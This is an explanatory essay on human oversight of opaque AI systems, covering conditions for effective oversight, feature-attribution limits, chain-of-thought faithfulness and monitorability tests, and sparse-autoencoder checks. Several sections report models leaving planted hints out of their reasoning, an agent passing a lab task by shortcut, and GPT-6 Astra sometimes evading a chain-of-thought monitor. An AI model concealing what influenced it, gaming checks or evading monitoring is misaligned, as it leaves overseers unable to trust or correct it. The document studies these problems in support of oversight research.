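# Human oversight of opaque automated systems: when it is real, when it is only apparent, and what it costs

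## What would it take to oversee a system nobody can see into?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching, checking, correcting or stopping the system to prevent harm. Hospitals, banks and airlines rely on it, as do companies that use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. European law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. The system is often opaque, meaning that the people overseeing it cannot follow how it gets from input to output because the process is too complex, too fast or secret. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight of such systems can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

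A loan officer at a bank sees an applicant's credit score on her screen, with a recommendation to refuse the loan. An outside company built the scoring model, and she could not work out the score from the applicant's file. She reads the file, finds nothing odd and presses Confirm, and the bank's records now show that a named employee reviewed the refusal.

Saying that a loan officer "oversees" a scoring model can mean several things. She might understand the model, meaning she can follow how it gets from income, debts and missed payments to a number. She might only be able to predict its scores. After a few hundred files, she may guess most of them fairly well without knowing how the model weighs anything, but her guesses are most likely to fail on unusual applicants, where a check would be most useful. She might control the outcome, so that her decision changes what happens to the applicant.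 Or she might only answer for the outcome afterwards, to the applicant, her manager or a court.

A person can easily have one of these four without the others. Someone can ignore the score without knowing anything about the model, and an engineer at the scoring company may understand the model perfectly and have no say over any loan. Answering for the outcome is the easiest of the four to arrange, since it takes only a name on a form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts it as a failure of "tracing" when an organisation names a manager as responsible who neither understands the system nor can change it. Tracing is one of two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. The other, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The book's example of both failing is an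 Indian ration shop that depended on the Aadhaar identity system, where a person went without food and nobody identifiable bore effective responsibility for the denial.

### Why the overseer cannot follow the system

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. Many people lack the technical training to read the systems they can inspect. And machine-learning systems, at the scale where they become useful, are hard for even specialists to understand. The last two are much the same for the loan officer, because either way the model is too complex for her to understand. If the scoring company gave her the whole model, it would no longer be secret, but she would be no better able to check a score.

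Complexity can also come from volume. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how people supervise AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) recount a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one trivia question. Nobody hid the log, but it ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

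Burrell's list does not include speed, and the classic argument about it is much older. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that even if people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, there is no guarantee that they will do so before it finishes its task. Criticism that arrives afterwards prevents nothing, just as a driver can see a wall and react too late to avoid hitting it. Wiener was disputing a reassuring belief of his day that people can always change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. His technical example was the checkers program of the time, which adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and could beat the person who had programmed it after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

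An off switch does not answer this argument, because an overseer also needs timely information to know when to use it. Wiener compared paralysis, in which the muscles or motor nerves fail, with ataxia, in which they work but the patient cannot stand because he does not sense where his limbs are. An overseer with a working switch but no timely information is like the patient with ataxia. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner's knowledge of his sales lags, even though nothing in the factory moves too fast to see, and this is why Wiener wrote of two time scales that do not gear together. He concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

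This reasoning rests on a few examples, and the loan office suggests a limit to it. The model computes a score in an instant, but the refusal letter may not leave until the next morning. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) says that what counts is whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, not how much time passes. A bank can hold a letter overnight, but a car cannot delay an emergency stop. Speed therefore defeats oversight when the output cannot be delayed, and also when the organisation will not allow a delay, as when a bank expects its officers to clear a file every ninety seconds.

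### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers say a person is in the loop when she approves each action, on the loop when she watches and may intervene, and out of the loop when she takes no part while the system operates. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, since nothing passes without her, and the person on the loop to a switch, since the process runs unless she diverts it. The two positions are only one level apart on a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. If the loan officer goes to lunch, the applicant's file waits on her desk at level five, but at level six the refusal goes out when the time to veto it ends.

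One machine can combine these positions. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct. A person might still adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, and it is close to what Wiener calls for in his conclusion.

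Baum and Laux argue that someone on the loop, who monitors the system with real preparation and real power to intervene, may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision but does so without judging. They consider that approver a component of the process rather than its overseer, even though requiring approval intuitively seems the stronger safeguard. Credit scoring also gives some reason to doubt approval requirements. Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a score can already constitute an automated decision, regardless of who signs off afterwards.

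Oversight also depends heavily on which actions require approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in one of the detailed commands that follow. And if the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, it is only notifying the user. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's place in the process without specifying what she can do from there.

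### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). They define oversight as effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions.

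Causal power means that the officer's decision can make a relevant difference. She lacks it if the bank's software sends the refusal as soon as the model produces the score and the Confirm button only files a record, or if her overrides go to a head-office queue that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and include a broken stop button as another example. They distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, so an officer who could override the score but dreads the paperwork still has causal power.

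Epistemic access means that the officer knows enough about the situation she has to decide in, which is less than full understanding. If she knows that the model treats any gap in employment as lost income, and the file shows a year of parental leave, she knows enough to act without having seen the model's code. Without that knowledge, she could still override the model but wouldn't know when to do so.

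Self-control, in this definition, is the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and then follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. By the three-hundredth file of the day, the officer may have all the power and information she needs and still not be exercising any judgement.

Of the four conditions, fitting intentions are the hardest to secure through a job description. The officer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. A bonus for closing files works against this, and so does a rule that requires a written report for every override but none for agreement. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to have no good explanation for an override may not make it. A prejudiced officer is worse still, because she could meet the other three conditions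 and use her override to refuse people the model would have accepted.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. So the officer whose overrides disappear into a queue is not morally responsible for the refusals, even though her name is on them. The bank can still make her answer for them. Passi and Singh call people in her position a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the harm.

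Passi and Singh based their own list of requirements for oversight on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing AI agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Overseers need adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The first two requirements divide what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and one of the laboratory's cases shows why this division is useful. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method is to average the values for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists knew how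 to do the analysis properly, but they found the shortcut only when they looked at the agent's steps.

A loan officer who knows her model well but sees only its final score also cannot tell what that score is based on. A plausible score could rest on the debts of another customer with a similar name. Control, in Passi and Singh's sense, would let the bank set limits beforehand, such as barring the model from recommending refusal when half the file is blank. Without such limits, the officer has to catch the same known fault each time it occurs. Timely intervention would let her reverse a refusal before the applicant has lost the house. A monthly report of doubtful scores would inform her too late to help that applicant.

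According to Passi and Singh, builders of the agent systems they observed mostly provide means of intervention, sometimes provide control, and neglect knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The result is nominal oversight, in which a person formally supervises but in practice could not notice or change a bad outcome. Oversight becomes nominal if even one of these conditions is missing.

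The two accounts differ somewhat. An officer who has everything on Passi and Singh's list but does not care will approve whatever appears, and only Sterz and colleagues name what is missing. Their term "epistemic access", though, is too coarse to help a designer decide what to show the supervisor of an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Passi and Singh place more of the burden on the companies that build and deploy the systems, which have to provide the time, training and authority. Both accounts are rather weak evidence. Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis that deliberately leaves words like "sufficient" open, and Passi and Singh draw their cases from one laboratory. Neither measures how many errors an overseer catches once the conditions hold.

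### Had the system been wrong

Other definitions are based on results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than a symbolic gesture. These definitions can be applied by asking whether the person's presence would have changed the outcome if the system had been wrong.

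The question is counterfactual because good oversight often requires no intervention. If every score in a given week is correct, an attentive officer and an indifferent one will both confirm every file, and their records will be identical. For Baum and Laux, the difference is that the attentive officer would have stopped a defective output. A log of approvals therefore cannot show which kind of officer reviewed the files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the log exists but the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement.

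To find out whether oversight works, somebody has to create or replay a situation in which the system is wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for AI agents, with other AI models as supervisors. It uses replays of 87 runs to measure how much net damage each supervisor prevents, and how often it interferes in the 25 runs that were going well. Gemini 3.8 Flash prevented a net 29.1 points of damage and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27.5. These were the two best results, and the test can't separate them. A third supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised false alarms on 8 of the 25 successful runs. Those alarms did little harm in this environment, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. The results don't show how well human supervisors would do, but the same method can be used to test them.

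Two rates capture most of what such a test can show. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer stops or corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she stops or changes. Both are needed because an officer could achieve a perfect catch rate by overturning every score, or a false override rate of zero by overturning none. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's task as signal detection, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to raise the alarm.

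How the rates combine depends on how often the system errs. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 scores wrong, and the officer has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false override rate of 10 per cent. She corrects 40 errors and spoils 95 of the 950 correct scores, so the bank would have made fewer mistakes without her. If every mistake costs the same, she improves matters only when

catch rate × share of wrong outputs > false override rate × share of correct outputs.

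With these figures, her false override rate would have to stay below about 4.2 per cent. This limit gets stricter as the model improves. If wrong refusals do far more harm than wrong approvals, an officer who overrides many correct scores might still be worth having.

In a real loan office, even counting the errors is hard. The bank sees which borrowers default, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, so most wrong refusals go uncounted. To estimate its officer's catch rate, the bank would have to insert scores it knows are wrong into her queue, or lend to some of the people the model rejects.

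## Do explanations give a true account of what the system did?

The bank could give its loan officer an explanation with each score. Below the recommendation to refuse, her screen might list "missed payments −30, income −12, years at address +4". This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that the system itself or a separate method produces afterwards. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. An unfaithful list can look sensible, and the officer would then check the missed payments when the applicant's postcode had lowered the score.

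Faithfulness also depends on what she wants to know. The same list may be accurate about how this applicant differs from the average one but misleading about what would happen if he paid off a debt.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Lists like the officer's come from feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a number for its contribution to one output. A popular version uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has won together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines an input's Shapley value as its average marginal contribution across all possible groups of inputs. For input j,

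φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where p is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out j, and v(S) is the output when the system has only the inputs in S. The last bracket is what j adds when it joins the group. The fraction weights the groups as though the inputs joined one at a time in random order.

Take two systems with two inputs each, A and B:

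| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit to A | Credit to B | Fall if A leaves the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| System 2 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In System 1, A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after B, so its credit is the average, 6. B adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes after A, so its credit is 4. In System 2, A adds 6 and B adds 4 in either order. The credits are therefore the same in both systems, and they add up to the rise from 10 to 20. But they don't show what the output would have been without A, which is given in the last column. Averaging also hides the fact that A and B reinforce each other in System 1.

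Averaging can also give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Suppose the output is 10 with neither input, 14 with A, 16 with B and 12 with both. A raises the output by 4 on its own and lowers it by 4 when B is present, so its average credit is zero. An input that never changes the output always gets a Shapley value of zero, but a value of zero doesn't show that an input has no effect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of small models in which fixing one input is enough to guarantee the prediction, yet that input's score is zero under SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values.

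The phrase "has only the inputs in S" raises a further difficulty. A scoring model usually can't run with the income missing, so the method fills the gap with values from some background data and averages the results. The credits therefore depend on that data as well as on the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂², for a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The credit for x₂ is −3 if its values in the background data are spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The model is the same in both cases, and raising x₂ from 4 always lowers its output.

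*The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that misleading scores come from the usual choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each group of inputs, and not from Shapley's rule. This seems right as far as it goes, since the rule only divides up the value that v defines. But the bank must still choose v, and its officer will never see that choice. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation because it covers all 2ᵖ groups that p inputs can form, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out. For 30 inputs, that is more than a billion groups, so working tools often approximate.

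### When credits are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends far beyond a few examples. Their main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means the credits add up to the difference between this output and the average output on the background data. Linear means if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would have got alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

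Suppose the officer wants to tell an applicant whether more savings would raise or lower his score, and she has only the credits to go on. For any rule she might use, the theorem says that

worst-case chance of being right when savings raise the score + worst-case chance of being right when they lower it ≤ 1.

If her rule is right at least 70 per cent of the time for every model in which savings help, it is right at most 30 per cent of the time for some model in which savings hurt. The rule's worst-case accuracies for the two kinds of model add up to at most 100 per cent, a total that a coin flip already reaches.

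The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input, where completeness makes that input's credit equal to this applicant's score minus the average score. Changing the model only for applicants unlike this one shifts the average, so the credit can take any value while the model stays the same near this applicant. Two models can also give the input the same credit even though, near this applicant, raising the input raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist whenever the type of model is flexible enough to be changed in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Their theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

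The networks people actually train might behave better than the worst case. But on average over one very simple family of curves, the sign of the credit was still wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what the networks did when one input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the input mattered locally. Simpler methods based on the slope at the example itself sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

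Their remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. To learn how more savings would affect the score, the bank can change the savings figure and run the model again. This is easy if the bank can run the model at will, but it may be impossible if an outside company keeps the model secret and charges for each score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but it also reports a positive result for attributions to whole groups. In the loan file, debts and missed payments might share one number. The officer would learn less about each, but the explanation would not split something that the model uses jointly.

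### Heat maps that ignore the network

For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining what the correctly trained network learned.

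When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a trained network's weights, the plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. The plain gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM works from the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. These maps looked plausible because people expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline.

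Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the measurements disagreed with the visual impression, and counts only two methods as having fully passed.

These tests are now less trusted as a way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggested that the original tasks had confounded the results, and built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images. The paper concluded that a good method must pass the test, but that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use it in that limited role. For example, *Disentangling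 Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own image model and found that the maps changed greatly. That rules out one serious fault, but nobody has a "correct" map to compare the result with.

### Why a stated reason need not be the cause

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, it produces a fluent paragraph. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that this paragraph is not the kind of explanation that SHAP or a saliency map is meant to give. The model runs again and produces the reason as it produced the answer, by predicting one word after another to suit the request. It doesn't look up the weights, training data or internal values behind the answer. Asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't ground the reason in the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts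 "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

A New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, and the reply was that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases. The reply came from the same kind of process that had generated the cases, so it added no independent evidence.

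Sarkar goes further and calls it theoretically impossible for the paragraph to reflect the process if the model has no access to information about it. That condition may not always hold. When a language model continues a conversation, its later computation draws on internal values from the earlier text, so some access is possible in principle. Whether the resulting words are accurate is then an empirical question. Sarkar also sees a proper use for exoplanations. A list of arguments for and against an answer can help the user judge the answer, provided that the software doesn't present the list as an account of how the model arrived at it.

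A language model can misdescribe how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, traced how the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one. The sum was right and the method it described is a valid way to add, but the network had not used that method. The description resembles explanations of addition that people write, which are common in training data.

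### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

Newer language models write a chain of thought, text that serves as reasoning, before they answer or act. Sarkar's argument applies less directly to this text because the answer can depend on it. The chain may still leave out something that changed the answer, and researchers test for this by planting hints in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. In their results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. In a related experiment, models rewarded in training for exploiting a hint learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

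Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or a leaked answer key. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, and had another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

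Chains of thought acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others: a leaked answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9 per cent and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. This pattern is a problem for oversight because cues like a user's opinion are far more common in ordinary work than leaked answer keys.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent, while Chen and colleagues had found 39. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Changing only the judge moved the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, it moved the rate from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent, apparently mainly because the more generous procedure accepted almost any mention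 of an expert, while the stricter judge required the answer to depend on one. Young compared the judges with each other but had no human-labelled cases to check them against. Some of the switched answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases an explanation that didn't mention it would be accurate.

Whether a user reads the chain of thought or only the final answer makes an even larger difference. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, against 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The data show only that the admission is missing from the answers. Young infers that the models systematically suppress it, but a model that has learned to write short answers would also leave it out. Either way, someone who sees only the answer would miss most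 of these cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the premise of all these tests, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A chain can omit one cause and still contain steps on which the answer depended, just as a doctor's notes can be honest without listing everything that influenced her. An omission therefore doesn't show that the chain is made up. But the chain doesn't help an overseer much if it leaves out the cause the overseer needed to know about, such as a customer's remark that swayed a credit assessment.

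### From faithful to monitorable

An overseer may be able to work with an incomplete account if it contains enough to reveal trouble, so much recent work measures monitorability, or how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what the model did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called it a "new and fragile" opportunity. A few months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divided it into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time scored high on both in tests that put no pressure on them to hide anything.

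OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes and applies a larger set of tests that the company built in December 2025. One AI model does a task and another, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In some tests, the monitor has to say whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it has to say which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the output has some property, such as containing code that cheats to pass a check. The score combines how often the monitor detects what is there with how often it correctly reports that nothing is, much as a catch rate has to be considered alongside a false override rate. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and longer chains generally helped.

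Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were worse than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and some chains were empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed but did not close everywhere when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In one set of health questions, an intervention by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the intervention. The hint experiments found the same failure in far less capable models.

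However, a monitor that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. The monitor in these tests was a language model, which can read thousands of chains of thought that no person would have time for, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a human reader would do. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but accepts that auditing will need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

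The decline may continue because of changes in model design that have little to do with honesty. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so allow more computation without written text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until models write out none of their reasoning.

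### Reading the internals

If a model's words may leave out the cause, one alternative is to look for the cause in the network. As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

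activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the z's equal to zero.

Each entry d is a "feature". Researchers, or often another language model, look at the texts that activate it and give it a label such as "legal terminology". A score then measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features consistently scored higher than simpler alternatives.

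Researchers can change a model's features and see what happens, a check that no written explanation offers. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the example of a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers' diagram of the computation showed "Texas" as an intermediate step before "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a chain of thought that mentions Texas, because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

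The dictionaries also need checking, and the randomisation test has been applied to them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, but in many settings its features got labels that scored about as well as those from the trained model. A high score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

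Earlier work, however, had found that the scores did separate trained from random networks when the networks had only one layer, and that autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference in their smaller models. They suggest that a random network may simply preserve patterns already in the text, in which case the autoencoder is correctly describing a trivial computation. And the features differed in a way the standard scores don't measure. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

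In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder, for example by fixing its dictionary entries at random values or keeping them close to a random start. These partly randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features. Entries kept close to a random start can still learn something, so that part of the comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than "random" suggests. The editing result is more troubling because it means a successful edit does not prove that the dictionary matches the model's own categories.

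Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own choosing, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were common and others rare, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones. They still reproduced the activations well, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

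TopK's better result isn't conclusive, because Heap and colleagues mostly used TopK autoencoders when they got plausible features from random networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that TopK dictionaries also depended more on the random numbers used to start training. For one large dictionary for the model Llama 3 8B, training runs that differed only in these numbers shared just 30 per cent of their features. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of describing the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

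An auditor could therefore trust a feature for postcode if changing that feature reliably changed the loan scores. If she found no such feature in the dictionary, she could not conclude that the model ignores postcodes. She would learn more by changing the postcode in a few hundred files and running the model again.

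## Do explanations help people understand the system and catch its mistakes?

In experiments, explanations have raised people's sense of understanding and their willingness to accept advice much more consistently than their ability to catch wrong advice. Suppose the list on the loan officer's screen is faithful, and missed payments really did lower this applicant's score by 30 points. After a few weeks of reading such lists, the officer would probably say she understands the model. But she might still be unable to predict its score for a new applicant, and might catch no more of its mistakes than she did without the lists.

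### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called the "illusion of explanatory depth." Laypeople in their experiments rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, and their ratings consistently fell after they had to explain how these worked or apply what they knew. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and notes that the illusion is stronger for complicated causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or film plots. A person who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she knows it. When she tries to explain how a crossbow works, it is much harder to tell whether the explanation is complete, and she has probably had little practice at giving one. People also mistake knowing the names of a device's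 parts for knowing how the parts work together.

The officer's list makes this last mistake easy. It shows the effect of each input on one score. She can't tell from it whether missed payments count for less when the applicant has savings, because SHAP combines such interactions into a single number per input.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations produce the illusion, using a task much like hers. Participants played private lenders on an invented crowd-lending site. A model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. The screen showed 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with cells shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed exactly how much it changed the prediction. Having three or more dependents, for instance, lowered one applicant's predicted risk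 by 7 percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

The 107 participants recruited online first spent five minutes with the predictions alone, then rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they thought they knew which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 that they also knew the effect of each value and how the inputs interacted. Their average rating was 4.33, and it rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations. They then wrote an account of how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. Their average rating then fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. In a second group of 40 people, whom a moderator guided through the study by video call, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.73. In the online group, 72 per cent finished with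 a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations, as did 63 per cent of the moderated group.

The test results suggest that the lower ratings were more accurate. On average, the online participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so both groups had learned a little. The moderated group spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group, and its answers were somewhat closer to the model's predictions.

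People's confidence did not fall easily. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings but made little difference online. Answering the test questions did not meaningfully lower either group's average rating, even though most of the answers were wrong. The online group's ratings fell by a large amount only when participants saw the correct answers. A loan officer rarely sees the correct answers, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

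Everyone in the experiment saw the explanations before taking the test, so the results can't show how much the explanations improved people's predictions. The questions were also demanding, since most required participants to place the predicted risk in the right one of five ranges. Some of the final drop may have been an overreaction to a poor mark. But technical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the data or the model.

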